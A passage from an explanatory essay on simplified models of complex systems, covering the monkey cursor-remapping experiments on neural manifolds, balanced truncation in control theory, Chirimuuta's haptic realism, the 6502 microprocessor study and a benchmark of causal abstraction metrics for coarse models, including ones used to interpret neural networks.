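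Each day the researchers found the ten dimensions that best captured the units' shared activity, and called the space spanned by these dimensions the intrinsic manifold. They used factor analysis, a method related to PCA that separates shared variation from the noise specific to each unit. The interface converted the activity into ten numbers, and those numbers into the cursor's velocity. Once the monkey was controlling the cursor well, the researchers changed the mapping from activity to velocity in one of two ways.

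For an inside remapping, the researchers shuffled the ten numbers before using them to move the cursor. The monkey could then regain control by using its familiar activity patterns for different directions. For an outside remapping, they shuffled the units' signals before calculating the ten numbers, so the monkey needed patterns in which different units rose and fell together. Patrick Sadtler, in a statement from the US research institute NICHD, compared the task to using an upside-down computer mouse, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

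| | Inside remapping | Outside remapping |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analysed, monkey J | 28 | 39 |
| Sessions analysed, monkey L | 14 | 15 |
| Control of the cursor after practice | Proficient again | Still impaired |
| When the original mapping returned | Briefly worse | No worse |

In each session, monkey J did 600 trials with the new mapping and monkey L did 400. The last row is further evidence of learning, because an animal that has adapted to a new mapping should perform worse when the old one returns.

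Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two types of remapping were equally disruptive at first, moved the control directions through similar angles, and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. For monkey L, the researchers also made the number of possible shuffles the same for both types. They left out 14 sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials, ten of which used outside remappings. If the monkeys gave up because those mappings were hard, leaving out the sessions made the difference between the two types look smaller than it was.

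The dimensions predicted which new skills the animals could learn within a few hours, which is good evidence that they do more than describe the recordings. The evidence that there are ten of them is weaker. The best estimate averaged 9.8 but ranged from 4 to 16 on different days, and Sadtler and colleagues declined to say how many dimensions the motor cortex really has.

### What changes over hours and over days

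Sadtler and colleagues suspected that monkeys might be able to learn outside remappings with several days of practice. In 2019 Emily Oby and others from the same group reported that they could, and that the monkeys learned to control the cursor with patterns of activity they had not produced before. The limit therefore holds only for a time, much as the Phillips curve held until people came to expect inflation.

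Over a few hours, the monkeys were even less flexible and performed worse than the ten dimensions alone would imply. Nautilus' *Brains cling to old habits when learning new tricks* reports that the researchers had expected animals facing an inside remapping to adopt whichever patterns in the manifold worked best. Instead, the animals reused their existing patterns and attached them to different movements, which the Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) calls recycling.

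The dimensions also don't specify the order in which patterns occur. When a monkey moves the cursor from one target to another, its brain activity follows a path through the ten-dimensional space. The same path in reverse passes through the same states, so both directions are equally possible in a model that lists only the possible states.

Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They challenged animals to produce a natural sequence of motor-cortex activity backwards, as Pecchia describes in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*. The animals could see on a screen what they had to do and would earn a reward for doing it, but they could not reverse the sequence. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, called the sequences "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale". The neuroscientist Amy Orsborn was similarly cautious, writing in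 *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025) that the activity cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether weeks of practice could change it.

The speed of a sequence seems to be easier to change than its direction. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a brain-machine interface to move a cursor for between a fraction of a second and several seconds. Short and long movements in the same direction began from the same state of the motor cortex, but the activity in effect paused during the long ones.

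### Why variance is the wrong criterion for control

The cursor experiments might suggest that it is safe to keep the directions of greatest variance and ignore the rest. A system with two independent states shows why it is not. Let u be an input that somebody controls and y the output they measure:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + large random disturbances
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u + small random disturbances
y = x₂

Suppose that when u is zero, the disturbances give x₁ a variance of 99 and x₂ a variance of 1. PCA with one component keeps x₁, which accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. But u does not affect x₁, and x₁ does not affect y, so the reduced model predicts no response to any input. In the full system, holding u at 5 raises y by 5 on average, which is five times its usual standard deviation. A model that kept only x₂ would predict this increase exactly, even though x₂ accounts for only 1 per cent of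 the variance.

Which state PCA keeps depends on the units, which are arbitrary. If somebody recorded x₂ in units a hundredth of the size, its variance would be 10,000 and PCA would keep it instead. Researchers often avoid this problem by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, but here that would leave PCA with no basis for choosing between the two states.

A less extreme version of the problem occurs in artificial neural networks used to model brain circuits. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* compares two ways these networks can produce the same output. In aligned networks, the output depends on the directions in which activity varies most. In oblique networks, it depends mostly on other directions, where the signals are small and large weights amplify them. A researcher who kept only the largest components of an oblique network's activity would discard most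 of what drives its behaviour.

### Balanced truncation

Control engineers have a method of reduction that starts from the input and the output. It applies to systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu
y = Cx

where x is a list of states, A describes how they influence one another, B how the inputs enter, and C how the states produce the output. A state is controllable if some input can bring the system to it from rest. It is observable if a system that starts there and receives no further input produces an output that reveals it. Both properties come in degrees. Some states take little input energy to reach, and some produce a strong output.

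It would be tempting to discard the states that are hardest to observe. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* explains the flaw in this, which is that a state may be hard to observe but extremely easy to control. Consider a single state with

dx/dt = −x + 100u
y = 0.01x

The output y is only a hundredth of x, but a steady input of 1 drives x up to 100, so y still rises to 1. The user cares about the combined effect of control and observation.

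Two matrices, known as Gramians, measure the two properties:

P = ∫ exp(At) BBᵀ exp(Aᵀt) dt
Q = ∫ exp(Aᵀt) CᵀC exp(At) dt

The integrals run from time zero onwards. P is large in directions that inputs reach easily, and Q is large in directions that strongly affect the output. The square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, in decreasing order, are the Hankel singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Engineers can choose new coordinates in which each state is exactly as controllable as it is observable, and its Hankel singular value measures both. Balanced truncation keeps the states with the largest values and drops the others.

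The Hankel singular value is 0.5 for both the single state above and x₂ in the two-state system, and zero for x₁. Balanced truncation therefore drops x₁, the state that PCA kept. Changing the units of x₁ or x₂ would not alter these values, because they depend only on the relation between input and output.

The method also limits the error in advance. If a system has n states and the engineer keeps r of them, then

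size of output error ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) × size of input

The size of a signal here is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. Suppose the Hankel singular values are 10, 4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Keeping two states guarantees an error of at most 0.9 times the size of the input, and keeping three reduces this limit to 0.3 times. With two states, the worst-case error cannot be less than 0.3 times the size of the input, because 0.3 is the largest discarded value.

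*On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits the upper bound on the error to Enns in 1984, and notes that the worst-case error equals this bound when the engineer discards only one value. For instance, an engineer who wrongly discarded x₂ would get a bound of 2 × 0.5 = 1. A steady input of 1 raises y by 1, so the error could be as large as the whole response.

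The guarantee holds only if the equations are linear and do not change over time, and the system is stable, so that it settles down when the input stops. All its states must also be controllable and observable. The state x₁ is not controllable or observable, but an engineer can remove it first without affecting the response. *On the Input-Output Behavior of a Geothermal Energy Storage* (2022) adds that the system must start from rest and that the values must all be different.

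In the terms of Beckers and colleagues, the allowed interventions are all the inputs that can enter through B, and the bound limits the worst-case error over them. The bound does not apply if someone cuts a connection in A or attaches a new sensor to x₁. A state is negligible only for a particular output, much as some parameter combinations become irrelevant when physicists observe a system coarsely.

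### Why variance worked for the monkeys

Control theory also helps explain why a criterion based on variance did fairly well in the cursor experiments. If random inputs of equal strength enter a linear system through the same channels as the control inputs, the covariance of its states is proportional to P. PCA then ranks directions by how easily the available inputs reach them, although it ignores whether they affect the output. PCA did not rank directions this way in the two-state example because the disturbances reached x₁ and the control input did not.

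The monkeys had to control the cursor with inputs from their own brains, and those same inputs had produced most of the variation in the recordings. The inputs therefore probably seldom drove activity along directions with little shared variation. The experimenters made such directions observable by connecting them to the cursor, but the monkeys still could not learn to use them within a few hours.

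Stimulating the motor cortex directly with an electrode would be different, because the input enters by another route and may easily push the cortex into states that the animal seldom produces. To predict the effects, researchers would need to measure how the cortex responds to stimulation. Even then they could not simply rely on the error bound, since cortical activity is not linear and the cortex's connections change with learning.

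### Tools for control or structure in the brain

Chirimuuta argues that the success of such simplifications does not show that the brain is simple. A brain is never in the same state twice, and no finite mind could represent it in full. Scientists have to impose order on it, and the order they choose depends on what they want to do. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she calls idealisation "a method for taming complexity", because complexity usually gets in the way of practical control. A useful model achieves a fit between the brain, the scientists' limited understanding and their purposes.

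She calls this view haptic realism, after the sense of touch. We learn about an object by handling it, and how we handle it affects what we learn. Real brains constrain which models work, but she calls the regularities in the models ideal patterns, which depend on the investigator as well as the brain.

Neural modes are one of Chirimuuta's examples. Researchers reduce the dimensions because nobody can picture a space with a hundred of them, and some then suggest that the brain simplifies its own task in the same way. She thinks this is the same kind of mistake that Stephen Jay Gould criticised in intelligence testing, where psychologists treated a mathematical summary of test scores as a physical thing. She also points out that in one study 12 dimensions accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance, and that nobody knows how much of the rest was noise and how much the brain was using.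 The two-state example supports her point, since only 1 per cent of the variance mattered there.

She also draws evidence from the older view of the motor cortex, in which each neuron has a preferred direction. Interfaces built on this view let animals control robotic arms even though some of the assumptions in their algorithms were false, because the brain adapted to the errors. Successful control is therefore weak evidence for a model when the system being controlled can compensate for the model's mistakes.

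Realists reply that successful intervention would be hard to explain if a model got nothing right about the structure of its target. Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that physicists have good reason to believe in electrons because they can use them to change other things, though Chirimuuta also counts him among the forerunners of her own view. Haueis's *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* summarises two further replies from a symposium on her book. Zoe Drayson says that a realist can accept very convoluted theories, and that practical goals may shape how scientists reach a theory without making it less true. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues object that haptic realism relies on causal interaction between scientists and brains. Chirimuuta then has to say whether those causes exist independently of anyone's mind.

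The objection from Constantinou and colleagues seems to me the harder one to answer. If we can learn anything by handling a brain, the brain must respond in ways we do not choose. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, finds a related tension, because Chirimuuta says without qualification that the brain could not be a computer, although her own view should make her wary of such claims about what the brain really is.

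The cursor experiments are better evidence for realism than a working interface is, because they also confirmed a predicted failure. The monkeys had an incentive to compensate for an outside remapping but did not manage it within the session, and it is hard to see how the scientists' convenience could explain that. But the experiments support only a modest realism, because they show only that something in the animal limits which patterns it can produce within hours. The limit could come from the wiring of the motor cortex or from the small range of commands that reach it from elsewhere in the brain.

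The experiments also do not identify the individual neural modes. Any ten-dimensional space has infinitely many sets of ten axes, just as a map's grid can be turned to any angle, and the difference between inside and outside remappings is the same whichever set a researcher uses. The claim that particular modes are the brain's basic units therefore needs other evidence. Researchers can test such inferences on systems they already understand, like a microprocessor.

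The disagreement matters most to an interface designer when a patient wants to use the interface for a new task. A design based on one movement should carry over to others if the dimensions reflect lasting limits in the brain, but the designer will have to start again if they mainly reflect the laboratory task. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites evidence that several skilled wrist and grasping movements may share the same few dimensions, and that these can remain stable for a long time. This is encouraging for similar movements, but it is little evidence that a design would carry over to a very different task, such as playing the piano.

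## Tests of simplified models on ten simulated systems

A simplified model of a computer chip can be checked against a complete description of the chip, which nobody has for a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record every transistor and damage any one of them.

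### A chip studied as if it were a brain

The chip's "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one game for 186. The transistors in this last group carry out small general steps, such as adding two digits, which one game happened to need and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

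These interventions are cleaner than most in biology, because the experimenters set only one transistor from outside. The results are still misleading, because they link single transistors directly to whether a game starts. An engineer would explain the chip using coarse variables that lie between the transistors and the game, such as the contents of its registers (small stores that each hold one number).

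The other analyses did little better. Some transistors switched at a rate that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a method that treats one signal as influencing another if its past helps to predict the other's future, correctly showed the registers affecting the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Dimension reduction gave six components, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals explain little about how the chip computes.

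Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor and that they only watched the games start up. They also think that testing an idea about the chip would be much easier than discovering one from the recordings, since someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could look for them. But such testing requires a reliable way to tell whether a proposed coarse model is right.

### Ten pairs of models, broken on purpose

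Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared over thirty measures of how well a coarse model matches a system. They paired ten simulated systems, including the 6502 microprocessor, with coarse models that experts accept, then deliberately broke each pairing. A good measure should give a sound pairing an error near zero and a broken one a clearly larger error.

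| Detailed model | Coarse model | One way of breaking the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 128 gas particles that attract and repel one another | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Raise the density |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra equations | Multiply the prey's birth rate by 1.5 |
| 1,000 particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation in one dimension | Set the rate of diffusion to zero |
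| Vibrations in a 16 by 16 lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Make diffusion ten times too fast |
| Atoms with spins | Ising model | Double the interaction between spins |
| Neural network that ranks numbers | The ranking program it carries out | Reverse the ranking |
| Genes in six cells of a fly embryo | One rule linking a signal to a gene in neighbouring cells | Reverse the rule |
| Wires of a small adding circuit | Arithmetic on whole numbers | Replace "exclusive or" with "or" |
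| Voltages in a similar circuit | True-or-false logic | Add noise to the voltages |
| Transistors of the 6502 | Its logic gates or its instructions | Fix one digit of the accumulator at zero |

The ten systems include a neural network because its correct coarse model is known with certainty. A compiler called Tracr translated a short program into the network's weights, so the program describes exactly what the network does.

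### What the measures compare

Méloux and colleagues sort the measures into four families. The differences are easiest to see in a small example, which is also one of six controlled failures that they designed. In the detailed model, x determines m and y separately:

m = 2x + 1
y = 3x + 2

The coarse model wrongly claims that m causes y:

m = 2x + 1
y = 1.5m + 0.5

Substituting the first coarse equation into the second gives y = 3x + 2, so the two models agree whenever nobody interferes with m.

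Observational measures compare the two models' outputs in ordinary operation, for instance by the average squared difference, which is zero here. Functional measures compare how the output responds when an input changes, and in both models y rises by 3 for each unit of x. Information-theoretic measures assess what the internal states contain, for example by checking whether a researcher could recover the coarse variables from the detailed ones. This is possible here because m is present in both models.

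Causal measures involve setting variables inside the models. When x is 1, m is normally 3 and y is 5. If someone sets m to 10, y stays at 5 in the detailed model but becomes 15.5 in the coarse model. The same kind of failure occurred with the two sets of equations for the tomato plants, which agreed until a gardener clipped a leaf.

### The causal abstraction error

The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, turns this last comparison into a score. One version works as follows:

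1. Choose at random which coarse variables to set, and to what values.
2. Choose at random one of the detailed interventions that would carry out this instruction.
3. Run both models, and translate the detailed result into coarse terms with the abstraction map.
4. Measure the distance between the two results, and average it over many repetitions.

A second version starts from a random intervention on the detailed model and translates it into one on the coarse model. Both versions use the same comparison as the theory of Beckers and colleagues, but take an average where that theory's basic definition takes the worst case. The average is easier to estimate, but Méloux and colleagues draw values evenly across each variable's range, which few users would do. In the room with one sensor, drawing values this way would include far too many uneven temperatures and exaggerate the coarse model's error.

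The more original part tests what the coarse model leaves out. A coarse model that ignores a detailed variable implies that the variable makes no difference to the rest. To check this, the researchers disturb the ignored variables at random while making the other interventions. If the coarse outcome changes, the error goes up.

Another designed failure shows why this is necessary. A coarse model describes a chain of variables, each 0 or 1, in which x sets m and m sets y. It ignores two other variables, a and b. In the broken version, y is 1 if m is 1 or if a and b differ. As long as a and b both stay at 0, no experiment on x or m can reveal their effect on y. If m, a and b each take the value 0 or 1 at random, the coarse model is wrong whenever m is 0 and a and b differ, which is a quarter of the time. Eleven such trials would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

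### Which failures each measure detected

One of the existing causal measures came from research on neural networks. It relies on interchange interventions, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Causal Abstraction* as fixing variables inside a model to the values they would have had with a different input. Suppose that a network adds 27 and 64 to get 91 and that, according to a coarse model, it stores a "carry" of 1 from the units column. The researcher runs the network again on 18 and 11, which need no carry, and copies the values from the part that supposedly stores the carry into the first run. If the coarse model is right, the network should now output 81. The measure is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction.

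The table compares this measure with the causal abstraction error, with and without the disturbance of ignored variables.

| Designed failure | Interchange | Error without disturbance | Error with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ignored resource affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An ignored second route to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A wrong intermediate value, cancelled by a later error | Missed | Detected | Detected |
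| A false claim that m causes y | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A wrong rule for a state that never occurs naturally | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A missed effect of m on y | Missed | Detected | Detected |

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures detected the failures consistently, and only the full causal abstraction error caught all six.

The third row shows a weakness of interchange. The detailed model has m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the coarse one has m = 3x and z = 2m/3 + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives z = 13 in both models, because each copies its own value of m. Setting m to 6 in both gives z = 9 in the detailed model and z = 7 in the coarse one. The last two interchange results are harder to explain, since similar reasoning suggests that interchange should have missed the fifth failure and caught the sixth.

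Méloux and colleagues designed these failures to be invisible in ordinary behaviour or to appear only under particular interventions, which is why measures of fit missed them. The ten systems allow a fairer comparison, because many of the broken models there also predict the wrong output. Causal measures still separated sound from broken pairings best. Some of the other measures gave large errors even for sound models, and some failed to detect many broken ones. The comparison was not entirely even, because the cut-offs for a pass came from the results themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that they used too few samples for one functional measure, the Sobol indices, in several systems.

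The ten systems also provide little evidence about the disturbance test, because in most of them the coarse model ignores nothing that the test could disturb. One appendix lists the fly genes and the adding circuit as exceptions, but according to another, the adding circuit has no ignored variables either. The evidence for this part of the measure therefore comes mainly from the first two designed failures. In the fifth, the disturbance slowed detection because it sometimes pushed the detailed system into unnatural states and raised the error of the sound model.

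### The gas and the predators

Méloux and colleagues first simulated the gas at a low density and a temperature at which the effects of attraction and repulsion roughly cancel. Both laws had small errors, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted quantity | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, from volume and temperature | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume, from pressure and temperature | 0.040 | 0.052 |
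| Temperature, from pressure and volume | 0.028 | 0.044 |

They describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions, but in this table it does better only for pressure. Each figure comes from ten samples, so the differences may not mean much. The ideal law's good results do fit the case of carbon dioxide near 715 K.

As the researchers packed the particles more tightly, the ideal law's error rose steadily, while the van der Waals error stayed below 0.05 for longer. By nine times the original density, both laws had failed almost completely. They also failed in a cold gas, where the particles clump together. When the researchers replaced temperature in the ideal law with its square root, the error in the pressure rose to about 0.7, so the score reflects how wrong a law is as well as whether it is wrong.

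However, the error covers only the listed interventions, which set the pressure, volume or temperature of a gas in a box. An engineer therefore cannot infer from an error of 0.023 what happens at a valve.

Méloux and colleagues count placing the predators and prey on a grid, where they meet only their neighbours, as a change that breaks the pairing. The Lotka–Volterra equations then give the wrong numbers, but the Volterra principle also held in Weisberg and Reisman's spatial simulations. A grower who needs to know only the direction of a change could therefore reasonably keep a model that fails this benchmark. An error measure that counted only wrong directions would allow for this. The benchmark set the starting populations and did not test the effect of a poison.

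### The cost of finding rare errors

For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the broken pairing from the sound one nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measured pressure fluctuates. Faults would probably be harder to detect in a new coarse model, because a researcher would have no sound pairing to compare it with, and most of the deliberate faults in these tests had frequent effects.

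Rare faults need many more trials. If a coarse model is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random trials all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Share of cases in which the model is wrong | Trials for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance that 30 trials show a failure |
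|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

Méloux and colleagues checked this relation with the ranking network. They tested it on lists of 2 to 15 numbers, using a coarse model that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of ten different numbers, that happens a tenth of the time. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 per number. Network size had no further effect.

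Someone who suspects where a model fails can test it there, which works far better than random trials. For example, a single list with the smallest number first would have exposed the faulty ranking rule. Without such a suspicion, random trials help only if they include the conditions in which the model will be used, and the data behind the Phillips curve did not include those conditions.

### Maps that can fit almost anything

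All these tests take the abstraction map as given. If researchers can instead search for a map that makes the test succeed, a good score can be almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, interchange interventions will show that any coarse model that solves a task fits any neural network that solves it. The proof needs a few technical assumptions, mainly that each layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output.

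Their experiments also used language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task at all. The task was to name the recipient to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Yet with a flexible map, the coarse model predicted the result of every swap. An untrained network scrambles its input but can preserve the information in it. A flexible enough map can unscramble the input, work out the answer and put it back in a form that produces the right output, so the researcher credits the network with a computation done by the map.

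Testing the map on sentences with names that had not appeared during fitting did expose the problem, because its accuracy on them was low. Restricting maps to simple linear ones also helps, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists, who often fit linear maps between brains and models, disagree about whether they are too permissive or too restrictive.

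Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that even linear maps can mislead. In a language model that adds two-digit numbers, they found a "carry" that passed the swapping test. It joined two unrelated directions in the network's activity, one that differs between sums with and without a carry, and another that shifts the answer by ten. When they removed both directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it apparently did not rely on them to add. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, which makes this strong evidence rather than proof.)

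Such a variable works well for someone who only wants to change the answer by ten, but it would mislead someone who expected that removing it would stop the network from carrying. The swapping test covers only the first intervention, so a variable can pass it without being part of how the system normally works.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

Méloux and colleagues built their maps by hand and allowed each detailed variable to belong to at most one coarse variable. This rules out many contrived maps but, as they acknowledge, not all. The gas and predator systems needed almost no mapping, because their simulators already output pressure or the number of animals. The benchmark therefore tests whether a measure can be used to evaluate a proposed coarse model. It does not address how to find the right variables, the problem that Jonas and Kording could not solve.

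It also requires a detailed model that researchers can run as often as they like. Geiger and colleagues stress how unusual this is, since people can measure and set every variable in a neural network exactly, but not in the weather, a brain or an economy. Even a detailed simulation is an approximation. The 128 simulated particles only approximate carbon dioxide, so a law that fits them may still be wrong about a real cylinder of the gas.

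Méloux and colleagues prove a result that partly helps with this. If the interventions at each level match up and the distance is of a suitable kind, the total error along a chain of models is no more than the sum of the errors at each link. For example, if a gate-level model of the chip has an error of 0.02 relative to the transistors, and an instruction-level model has an error of 0.03 relative to the gates, the instruction-level model is off by at most 0.05 relative to the transistors. But the first link in most chains is between nature and a simulation, and researchers can measure that error only by intervening on the real system. This can be much harder than running thirty interventions on a laptop. Testing torcetrapib alone took a large clinical trial.
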